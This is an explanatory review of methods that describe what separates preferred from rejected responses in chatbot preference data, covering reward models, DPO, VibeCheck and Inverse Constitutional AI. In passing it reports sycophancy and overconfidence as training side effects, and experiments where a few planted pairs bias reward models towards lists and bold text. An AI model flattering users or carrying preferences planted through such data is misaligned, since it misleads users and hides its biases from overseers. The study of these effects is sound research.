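# Automatically describing what separates preferred from rejected responses in preference data

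## What preference data records, and what a description of it can claim

Companies that build chatbots collect comparisons in which a person writes a prompt, reads two responses and picks the better one. Each choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which response was preferred and which was rejected. Developers train language models on datasets that often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and public leaderboards use the same kind of data to rank models.

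Preference data records which response an annotator chose, but not whether they chose it for its length, warmth, confidence or something else. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that training on many such choices can have unintended side effects, including overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy). This is why there is interest in description methods, which are automatic procedures that state in words how two sets of texts differ, here the preferred and the rejected responses. A typical output is a phrase like "uses bulleted lists".

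A description such as "prefers lists" could mean that lists are more common in preferred responses, that they predict the label when other features are held fixed, that they caused the annotators' choices, or that a model trained on the data will learn to write them. These claims require different evidence, and one can be true of a dataset while another is false.

### From a choice to a trained model

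A preference pair records very little information. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected an early dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%.

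The usual next step is to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts which one people would choose. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction, because only differences count. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards text that scores well, with a penalty for drifting too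 far from the original model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and take the score from the language model itself. In this method, DPO, the score of a response is β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. These scores go into the same formula as a reward model's scores. Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a stronger push on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The update acts on the entire text of a response, and the objective does not separate its facts from its tone, length or formatting.

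Leaderboards use the formula too, scoring each model rather than each response. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). But *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) observes that neither a reward model nor an aggregate statistic can explain why one text won over another.

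### Embeddings, judges and sparse autoencoders

One tool for describing preference data is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's gives a vector that represents how the two differ, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents such a vector with a few active features out of many. It has to rebuild the original vector from those few, which pushes each feature towards a single concept, such as the use of emojis. The features come without names, so researchers usually have a language model name each one from examples.

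An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a text has a property, or which of two texts has more of it. Developers also ask judges which response is better overall and use the answer as a label. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents this as a scalable approximation of human preferences that would be very costly to collect. But judges have biases. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 favoured longer responses, bold text and lists, and that GPT-4 typically favoured them more strongly.

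### The datasets

Eight datasets recur in this literature, and they differ in where the responses come from and in who, or what, supplied the label.

- HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset described above. Its core part has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from "red-teaming", where crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.
- Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, collects votes from visitors who write their own prompts and learn the models' names only after voting. It had about 240,000 votes by January 2024; since a change of name in January 2026 it is simply Arena, with more than 5 million monthly users.
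- PRISM dates from late 2023. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and participants from many countries rated every response from 1 to 100, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, describe.
- AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's response with one of GPT-4's own. A set of 648 comparisons, each labelled by four human annotators, goes by the same name.
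- Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), takes all four candidate responses from one model, which has instructions to express diverse values. Some annotators also wrote down why they chose as they did.
- Reddit (SHP, for Stanford Human Preferences) pairs comments written by people, with upvotes as the label.
- Tulu here means the preference mixture for Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It combines responses from the model in training with responses from other models.
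- Dolci belongs to the same institute's later model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Some of its labels come from a GPT judge. Others come from a heuristic called delta learning, which counts a stronger model's response as preferred over a weaker model's without anyone comparing the two. Before filtering, the preferred response was often the longer one.

A response can be labeled "preferred" because a crowdworker chose it, because it received more upvotes, or because it came from a model assumed to be stronger. Dolci's labels are of the last kind, so a description of the dataset may reflect only the differences between two models, not anyone's taste.

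### What the responses allow the labels to reveal

Movva and colleagues, whose own method finds features with an SAE and tests them by regression, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two responses)

The factors depend on decisions by different people. Users or annotators supply the prompts, and the developer or platform sets the distribution of responses by deciding which models answer and how. Only the last factor, the choice between responses, contains anyone's preference.

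A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a dataset's pairs, so that the labels could reveal a preference about it. It depends only on the prompts and responses. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values: if both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, labels cannot show which the annotators would rather read. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response was chosen, so identifying one also requires the labels.

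Before paying for any labels, a team can list the preferences its data could measure. This list helps in interpreting a description that doesn't mention some feature. The annotators may have been indifferent to the feature, or the responses may never have differed in it, and a list of expressed preferences can't distinguish the two. This problem motivated the Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism* argues that existing data collection methods make certain preferences impossible to learn, so the model used to build the dataset was explicitly prompted for varied responses.

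The first two factors can also change while the annotators stay the same. Arena picks which two models a visitor sees, and it changes the sampling weights as it adds and removes models, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). If new models all format their responses alike, preferences about formatting will become harder to measure, even if voters care about it as much as before. Researchers also filter the prompts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, from the datasets they studied, so their descriptions cover what people reward in the remaining, more subjective conversations.

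### Four claims about 400 pairs

Suppose that in 400 pairs exactly one response has a bulleted list. The response with the list is longer in 300 of these pairs and shorter in the other 100. Annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time, whatever its format.

| | Pairs | Wins for the list response |
|---|---|---|
| List response is longer | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| List response is shorter | 100 | 30 (30%) |
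| All | 400 | 240 (60%) |

Lists win 60% of the time although format has no effect on anyone's choice.

Lists are more common in preferred responses here, since 240 preferred responses have one and only 160 rejected responses do. Counting is enough to establish this. Zhang and colleagues counted words in about 50,000 Arena comparisons and found an average of 192 in the preferred responses and 160 in the rejected ones. These averages describe the dataset, but they don't show whether voters wanted length or something that tends to come with it.

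In the example, lists do not predict the label when length is held fixed. Among the 300 pairs where the list response is longer, it wins as often as any longer response would, and among the other 100 it loses as often as any shorter one would. A logistic regression with both features gives the list a weight of zero. On real data, the result depends on which other features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM responses to the same prompt, holding fixed eleven other text features, the model that wrote each response, and the response's position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more, so lists and headings predict ratings in PRISM beyond what length explains. The figure for length fell to 1.84 when participants rated two responses from the same model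 later in a conversation, which suggests that even a careful estimate applies only to the kind of comparison it came from.

Causal claims require still more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which an association in preference data can be read as causal, and ordinary data collection puts at least two of them in doubt. One is that nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people see and which they like. Their example is a population of medical experts and lay users. The experts ask niche questions, receive responses full of jargon, and also care more about detail than lay users do. Pooling the two groups makes jargon look more attractive than it is to most users. Participants in HH-RLHF, Arena and PRISM all wrote their own prompts, so this concern applies to all three datasets.

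The other condition is that every combination of features has some chance of occurring. In the example, only the 100 pairs with a shorter list response make it possible to separate the effect of format from that of length. If the list response had been longer in all 400 pairs, it would have won 280 of them, and no analysis of the labels could have shown whether the preference was for lists or for length.

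Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal what influenced their choices. PRISM participants rated their reasons for choosing a response, but Chen and colleagues found that those reasons followed the qualities people perceived in a response more closely than its measurable features. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Someone who says they chose the more informative response may therefore be sincere and still have been swayed by its length.

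An experiment with counterfactual pairs can test more directly whether an attribute affects preferences. Each pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute. Zhang and colleagues built 200 such pairs by removing the list from existing responses, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the list about 76% of the time. This is good evidence that lists sway GPT-4 Turbo, but it is no evidence about the people who voted on Arena, since they never saw those pairs.

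The claim that a model will learn to write lists from the data can be true even if annotators did not care about lists. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified form of DPO in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses, and the first update moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature. In the example, that average is (240 − 160)/400 = 0.2 for lists and (280 − 120)/400 = 0.4 for being the longer response. The model therefore starts to favour lists at the first step, half as fast as it starts to favour length.

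Later steps undo this if the model has length available as a separate feature and trains for long enough. The weight on lists then returns to zero, because length already accounts for every regularity in the labels. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on such a bystander feature will "generically" stay away from zero, meaning unless the terms happen to cancel. Here they cancel exactly, since the labels depend only on length.

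Real training is unlikely to remove all the weight on lists. Some will remain if training stops early. If the model has no clean feature for whatever annotators were responding to, it will use lists as a proxy. With lists as the only feature, the fitted weight is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the model predicts a 60% win for any response that has one. Even with no weight on lists, a model that learns to write longer responses will produce more lists if its long responses tend to contain them.

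Experiments with planted labels confirm that reward models pick up preferences no annotator held. Zhang and colleagues started with a dataset without lists, and a reward model trained on it chose the list version of a response 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when they added pairs in which a response with a list beat one without, amounting to 0.7% of the data. With 1.4% of such pairs and 0.7% favouring bold text, it was 80%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a similar test with the same two proportions, after which a standard reward model chose lists 92.5% of the time. The size of the effect evidently depends on the rest of the training set-up. In both cases, a count of lists across the full dataset could easily have missed the cause, since the planted pairs made up only about one in fifty.

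## Describing in words how two collections of text differ

Description methods try to find the features that differ as well as measure them, so that no one has to think of a feature, such as lists, in advance. Many of these methods build on a more general problem that Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. Given samples from two collections of text, the task is to find a sentence that is true more often of texts from one than of texts from the other. The collections could be tweets from two different years, or a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on. For preference data, the obvious choice is to put all the preferred responses in one collection and all the rejected ones in the other.

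A description's score measures how well it tells the two collections apart. People see one random text from each collection and choose which fits the description better. They choose the text from the first collection every time if the description is perfect, and half the time if it is useless. Finding a good description is hard because there are far too many possible sentences to try, and having people check even a few dozen candidates on hundreds of texts is expensive.

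### A proposer and a verifier

Zhong and colleagues used one model to suggest descriptions and another to check them. They gave the first model, GPT-3, only five texts from each collection because its prompt had little room for more, and had it complete a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Two collections usually overlap, so five random texts from each may not show how they differ. They therefore trained a classifier to predict which collection a text came from, and took many of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently. Thirty prompts with two completions each gave 60 candidate descriptions.

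The verifier, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, checked each candidate on 400 random pairs with one text from each collection. It received both texts and a question about whether the first fitted the description better, then the same question with the texts swapped. Let p be the share of pairs in which it answered yes for the text from the first collection, and q the share in which it answered yes for the text from the second. Then

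score = ½ (1 + p − q)

A description with p = 50% and q = 20% scores 0.65. The score depends only on the difference between the two proportions, so a verifier that always answers yes gives every description 0.5. The system returned the five candidates with the highest scores.

Neither model came ready for this job. The researchers fine-tuned both on 302 descriptions, using example texts that GPT-3 wrote and crowdworkers checked.

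The researchers tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class, for example as being about sports. They then rated how close the best of the system's five descriptions came to the human one, without knowing which version of the system they were rating.

| Version of the system | Tasks with the same or a close meaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no verifier | 7% |
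| Same model, with the verifier | 31% |
| Same model, fine-tuned, with the verifier | 61% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned, with the verifier | 76% |

"Close" was fairly generous, since "is about sports team" counted as close to "is about sports". On a strict reading, the best system matched the human answer in 57% of tasks. These models are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current system would recover. The benefit of the verifier is more likely to carry over, since checking candidates on more data quadrupled the recovery rate without any change to the model that wrote them. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) still uses this design, applied to photographs. A Qwen3 model proposes ten differences from 20 images per set, and a ranker tests them on the full sets.

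The human answers were sometimes worse than the system's. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can separate subjective from objective sentences. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries, which is where the dataset's creators had found the sentences.

In a spam dataset, the system found that spam had more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own work messages containing links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. The test was tiny, but it suggests that the classifier had learned to associate links with spam.

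### A stated goal and a held-out test

A true description of how two collections differ can still be useless. If one collection holds essays with high marks and the other essays with low marks, "achieves higher scores" separates them perfectly but doesn't help a teacher. The equivalent for preference data would be "is the better response". Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* by adding a goal to the proposer's prompt, such as understanding which writing style earns high marks.

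They also made the test stricter. The system sees only half of each collection, and the other half is reserved for checking its output. The measure of validity is

V = (average fit in collection A) − (average fit in collection B)

where three crowdworkers judge how certain they are, from 0 to 1, that the description is true of a text. If the description is simply true or false of each text, V is the difference between two proportions. A t-test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the description were no more common in A.

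In this version, a description has to be true or false of a single text, whereas the 2022 verifier compared two. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 rewrite comparisons, turning "is more likely to include slang" into "includes slang". This loses information about a feature like length, because annotators choose the longer of two responses even if neither is long.

Three of the researchers rated candidates from 0 to 2 for relevance to the goal, novelty (whether someone could have thought of it in five minutes without the data) and significance (how useful it would be to know). Including the goal in the prompt raised average relevance from 1.20 to 1.68 and average novelty from 0.97 to 1.24. The raters agreed only moderately on relevance and less on novelty, but each rater gave higher ratings to the candidates produced with a goal.

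One of the two benchmarks, SynD5, consists of 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, the two collections differ in a way that matters for the goal and in a more obvious way that does not. For example, one might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, while the other is mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal is to compare topics, "is in English" is wrong. GPT-4 with a goal and a validator (the new name for the verifier) gave the right answer 27% of the time. This fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the validator and 5% without either. Counting similar answers as correct raised the best figure to 53%. GPT-4 is old by now, but these scores are low for problems designed to have an answer.

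The other benchmark, OpenD5, has 675 real problems without known answers, from airline reviews to song lyrics. The system produced 3,296 descriptions. Checking them with crowdworkers was expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that looked promising and spent about $1,500 testing them on the held-out half of the data. Thirteen remained significant after a correction for multiple testing that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's, which could mean that family matters more to them, or just that they mention other people more.

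The researchers chose the 21 descriptions partly because they were likely to pass, so the 13 that passed can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 are true. Crowdworkers also saw smaller differences than the automatic validator did. For those 13 descriptions, V averaged 0.12 according to crowdworkers and 0.29 according to the validator. Some of that gap is probably due to selection, since the automatic figures come from the half of the data in which the system had found the descriptions. Even so, people need to check an LLM judge's estimate of how much two collections differ before relying on its size.

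### VibeCheck

The systems above compare two collections of text. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) instead compares two language models using paired responses to the same prompts. It describes their differences along axes, called vibes, that have a low and a high end, such as "formal" to "friendly".

GPT-4o reads the prompts and both models' responses in batches of five and lists axes on which they differ. After merging duplicates, two LLM judges (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B) decide for each pair which response is higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its answer depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie for that judge. The combined result is 1, 0 or −1. VibeCheck then applies three tests:

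- **Agreement.** The two judges must agree beyond chance. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the system drops axes below 0.2.
- **Telling the models apart.** The average result on an axis shows how consistently one model is higher. Axes below 0.05 go too. A logistic regression on the remaining axes then predicts which model wrote which response.
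- **Predicting preference.** A second regression uses the same axes to predict which response people preferred.

The system then returns to the pairs whose models it misidentified, prompts GPT-4o for axes it missed, and repeats the process.

Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, where Llama was about as popular as the other two despite doing worse on standard benchmarks. Ten axes identified the model correctly in 80% of held-out pairs and predicted the vote in 61%. Llama used more formatting and humour and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to prefer all three traits.

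For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o write ten axes without looking at any responses. These preset axes identified the model in only 72% of pairs, but they predicted the vote in 61%, the same as the axes based on the data. Basing the axes on the data helped tell the models apart but, across all prompts, did not help predict which responses people preferred.

Comparing only two models creates another problem, because any habit of the more popular model will correlate with preference, whether or not it influenced the choice. On a set of mathematics problems that both models had solved, LLM judges preferred GPT-4o to Llama-3-405B 76% of the time. VibeCheck's axes identified the model in 97% of pairs and predicted the preference in 73%, slightly less than always guessing GPT-4o would have. The Arena result is less affected by this problem because Llama won half of its comparisons there,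 so knowing which model wrote each response would not have helped predict the preference. But Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that other confounders remain. For example, a response may seem engaging because it is accurate.

The judges also agreed less on some of the features that matter most for side effects of training. On Arena, kappa was 0.64 for bold and italic text but 0.41 for an axis from projecting confidence to admitting limitations, and 0.40 for conciseness. Different runs of VibeCheck can also produce different axes, so a missing axis is weak evidence that a difference doesn't exist.

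### Why preference data should be compared pair by pair

Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) observe in *What is different between these datasets?* that items in two datasets do not usually correspond one to one. In preference data, each preferred response is paired with a rejected one, but pooling the responses into two collections discards the pairing.

The loss affects the proposer first. Both collections answer the same prompts, so they cover largely the same topics overall, but a handful of random texts from each will differ mainly in topic, with a recipe on one side and tax advice on the other. The proposer is therefore likely to waste candidates on topics, which the verifier will then reject. It is also rarely shown a refusal alongside a response that complies with the same request, which is where a preference about refusals would be easiest to notice.

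Pooling also makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, all with harmful requests. In 480 pairs both responses refuse, in 480 neither does, and in the other 40 exactly one refuses. Annotators choose the refusal in 30 of those 40. The preferred collection then contains 510 refusals and the rejected one 490, or 51% against 49%. If the collections are treated as independent samples, this 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points and looks like noise. A comparison within pairs uses only the 40 pairs where exactly one response refuses, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand.

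The difference is 2 points either way, but pairing shows that it consists of a strong preference in a few pairs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) separate these quantities in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a study of methods for comparing two models. The frequency of a description is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is how often it then points to the right side. The difference between proportions combines them:

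difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

In the example this is 0.04 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.02. One description in the study was that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. It applied to 3.4% of held-out pairs and was right on all of them. A description that applied to every pair and was right 51.7% of the time would have the same difference but would be much less interesting.

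In the pipeline that produced this description, a language model lists the differences between two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The system groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence. An LLM judge then tests the sentences on 500 new prompts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar sequence as a baseline, and Inverse Constitutional AI also works from labelled pairs. Kempf and colleagues found that their pipeline did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and gave more abstract descriptions. Their pipeline also detected that the fine-tuned model's average response length had fallen from 496 tokens (word fragments) to 68, which the SAE method missed. Neither method detected another model's hidden assumption that its users were women, because the assumption never appeared in its responses to these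 prompts.

Pairing does not help when a feature is good in one context and bad in another. One example is refusal in a set of 200 pairs, half with ordinary questions and half with harmful requests, where exactly one response in each pair refuses.

| Prompt | Pairs | Refusal preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 100 | 25 |
| Harmful request | 100 | 75 |
| All | 200 | 100 |

Annotators have a clear preference in both kinds of conversation, but the preferred and rejected collections each contain 100 refusals, so a proposer and verifier would find no difference. Comparing responses within pairs would also suggest indifference, because refusals win 50% of the time. The pairwise comparison at least shows that in many pairs only one response is a refusal, which is a reason to split the pairs by type of request.

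HH-RLHF looks much like this. Movva and colleagues found that, with length held fixed, responses were 14 percentage points less likely to win if they expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly, and also 14 points less likely if they went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. A single feature called "refuses or deflects" would mix these opposite preferences. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on the same dataset and reported that individual features had weak effects but their interactions mattered. Of the four features they added to a text-only model, an indicator for refusals improved prediction the least. A reader could easily conclude from this that annotators hardly cared about refusals.

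Mixing datasets can cause the same cancellation. On Arena, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and Movva and colleagues confirmed that the feature identified correct refusals of toxic requests. HH-RLHF shows a clear preference in the opposite direction, so combining the two datasets would make both preferences harder to detect.

An average over all prompts can hide a feature that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Dunlap and colleagues found that responses with humour or emotional language tended to win on writing prompts and lose on science and coding prompts. In the Tulu 3 preference data, preferred responses average 443.9 tokens and rejected ones 441.3, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Averages this close could mean that length didn't affect preferences, or that people preferred long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

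A description can avoid the problem by including the context, as "engages violent or illegal requests instead of refusing" does. Sometimes the responses themselves supply this context. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt to their embeddings did not improve how well they predicted labels, perhaps because a response often reveals what the user asked for. "I can't help with that" reveals very little about the request, and some researchers handle such cases by explicitly conditioning features on the prompt.

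## Extracting principles from labelled pairs

The descriptions so far are statements about text, such as "uses bulleted lists". In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), Findeis and colleagues instead look for instructions that a judge could follow to make the same choices as the annotators. Each instruction is a principle, such as "select the more polite output", and a short list of principles is a constitution. The term "constitution" comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a language model uses them to label pairs for training. ICAI reverses this process by starting from the labels and looking for principles that could have produced them.

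### Compressing a dataset into a few sentences

ICAI searches for the constitution c that solves

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M gives when it follows c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. When the pairs are new to the method, this share is the reconstruction accuracy. Findeis and colleagues usually set n to five.

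This is a lossy compression problem, because a whole dataset of labels has to fit into five sentences from which a judge can recover them. The solution is not unique, since two quite different constitutions can recover the labels equally well. It also depends on M, which has to interpret the sentences and fill in whatever they leave open.

No one can try every possible constitution, so the ICAI algorithm takes five steps. One principle that it produced was "select the response that provides a numbered list format", and its path would look like this:

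1. Generate. A language model sees one pair, with the annotator's choice marked, and proposes rules of at most ten words that could explain the choice. If someone asked how to repot a plant and preferred numbered steps to a paragraph, the model might propose the list principle, but also "select the response that mentions drainage". Each pair goes through two prompts, one of which asks only for bad traits, on the pretence that the annotator was looking for responses to hide from users.
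2. Cluster. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings of all the proposals into k groups of near neighbours. The list principle would land in a group with "uses numbered steps".
3. Subsample. The program keeps one random proposal from each group, so the exact wording that survives is a matter of luck.
4. Test. A judge sees pairs without their labels. For each principle it votes for the response that the principle favours, or answers that the principle doesn't apply. On the 648 AlpacaEval pairs, the list principle applied to about 79. The vote matched the annotators' choice in 58 of these and went against it in 21.
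5. Filter. The program drops principles that are wrong more often than right and, by default, those that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n. The list principle applied to 12.2% of AlpacaEval pairs and would score 58 − 21 = 37, so it would pass the filter, though it might not make the top five.

To test a finished constitution, a judge reads all its principles together and picks a response in each new pair. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 AlpacaEval pairs and tested them on 65 others, repeating the experiment for a total of six runs. GPT-4o recovered 68% of the held-out labels with a constitution and 73% when it chose the better response without one. The constitution did not help because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. Decent reconstruction accuracy is therefore weak evidence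 that the principles are right, so the researchers also used datasets with planted rules and flipped labels.

### What the votes showed in three datasets

The votes on single principles are more informative than the score of a whole constitution. In a study of possible biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles and tested them on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Arena. They hand-picked those that looked like unwanted preferences, then had GPT-4o-mini apply them to about 13,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy first and relevance second. Relevance is the share of pairs a principle applies to, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it favours the response that annotators preferred.

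| "Select the response that ..." | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) | Arena (5,115) | PRISM (7,490) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is "overly lengthy" | 52% / 80% | 57% / 97% | 58% / 97% |
| has redundant information | 45% / 7% | 40% / 13% | 35% / 3% |
| has a numbered list | 73% / 12% | 62% / 46% | 72% / 18% |
| takes a "definitive stance without nuance" | 59% / 11% | 57% / 11% | 49% / 31% |
| avoids the complexity of an issue | 28% / 5% | 38% / 10% | 37% / 26% |
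| puts neutrality ahead of information | 50% / 2% | 41% / 10% | 58% / 46% |

Length is relevant to 97% of comparisons on Arena, but choosing the longer response predicts the preferred one only 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. Numbered lists are relevant to 12% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The preference in those comparisons is strong, with 73% accuracy, but it doesn't help predict the other 88%.

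Whether the weak length preference on Arena or the list preference on AlpacaEval matters more depends on the purpose. With relevance as the frequency, the formula from Kempf and colleagues gives a difference of 0.14 for length and 0.06 for lists, so length contributes more to the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. This average difference drives the first training step in the simplified DPO that Moya and colleagues analysed. But the list preference is easier to inspect and repair, because a person could read all 79 pairs in an afternoon.

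The length figure is also more precise than the list figure. It comes from nearly 5,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, while the list figure comes from only 79 pairs and has a margin of about 10 points.

The phrase "overly lengthy" overstates the evidence. It's hard to believe that 97% of Arena pairs contain an overly lengthy response, so the judge probably interpreted the principle as "is longer". The phrase seems to come from prompting for bad traits. Where the judge found a difference in redundancy, annotators mostly chose the less redundant response, so they seem to have liked longer responses but not padding.

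Even so, the best of the six constitutions generated from AlpacaEval's original labels began with "Select the response that includes redundant information". When GPT-4o-mini tested a nearly identical principle on all 648 pairs, the principle applied to 47 and agreed with the label in 21 of those. With only 65 training pairs, a principle can enter a constitution even if the rest of the dataset doesn't support it.

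Findeis and colleagues report a preference for assertiveness on AlpacaEval and Arena, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The principle "definitive stance without nuance" has an accuracy of 59% on AlpacaEval and 57% on Arena. The AlpacaEval figure comes from about 70 pairs, and a fair coin would do at least as well roughly one time in ten. The Arena figure comes from about 580 pairs and is much less likely to be luck. There is no such preference on PRISM. Yet annotators in all three datasets tended to reject responses that avoided the complexity of an issue, which sounds much like taking a definitive stance without nuance. Perhaps people like a clear answer as long as it admits that the question is hard, or perhaps the judge reacted to small differences in wording. The researchers suggest that annotators may have been pushing back against models that hedged too much.

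The datasets differ more clearly on neutrality. PRISM participants preferred the more neutral response in 58% of the pairs where the principle applied, while Arena voters preferred it in only 41%. PRISM consists largely of conversations about values and controversial topics, where people may want a chatbot to be neutral. On Arena, a response that puts neutrality ahead of information may seem evasive. The AlpacaEval figure of 50% is weak evidence because it comes from about 14 pairs.

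### Constitutions for groups of people

ICAI can also produce a separate constitution for each group of annotators. Earlier work on PRISM found that participants born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and those born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, but did not explain why. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second group rejected Llama-2-7b.

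The first group's constitutions mostly asked for concise answers, and the second group's often asked for more detail. GPT-4o recovered 77% of the first group's choices with that group's constitution, 58% without a constitution and 50% with the other group's. The gain for the second group was small, from 57% to 61%.

These results come from the same pairs that produced the constitutions, so some of the gain is probably overfitting. The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. Mistral-7b won all 30 of the first group's pairs, so "is concise and to the point" may describe the model rather than the participants. It would help to know whether pairs from people elsewhere who preferred Mistral-7b in PRISM produce the same constitution. VibeCheck's choice of pairs raises the same problem when it compares two models.

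A test on two Arena users had a similar weakness. One user supplied only 12 labels, and the best constitution for them included "select the response that provides context about the word 'plagiarism'". This principle may well help to recover one of the 12 choices, but it is a poor description of the user's taste.

### Scoring a fixed list of traits

ICAI words its principles afresh on every run, which makes datasets hard to compare. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a toolkit that reuses ICAI's votes but can apply them to a fixed list of 40 traits, such as "is more verbose" and "compliments the user's question or prompt". For each pair, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the experiments) decides which response shows more of the trait, or that neither stands out. The toolkit then calculates

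strength = κ × relevance

where κ is Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that VibeCheck also uses. Here it compares the judge's choices with the annotators'. Because the judge sees the responses in random order, the toolkit fixes chance agreement at 50%, and κ then equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Strength is therefore the same difference that the formula from Kempf and colleagues gives, on a scale from −1 to 1.

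The researchers applied the toolkit to PRISM, to 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, and to 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each labelled every pair. The MultiPref column below combines the human labels.

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
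| is more polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| compliments the user's question or prompt | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
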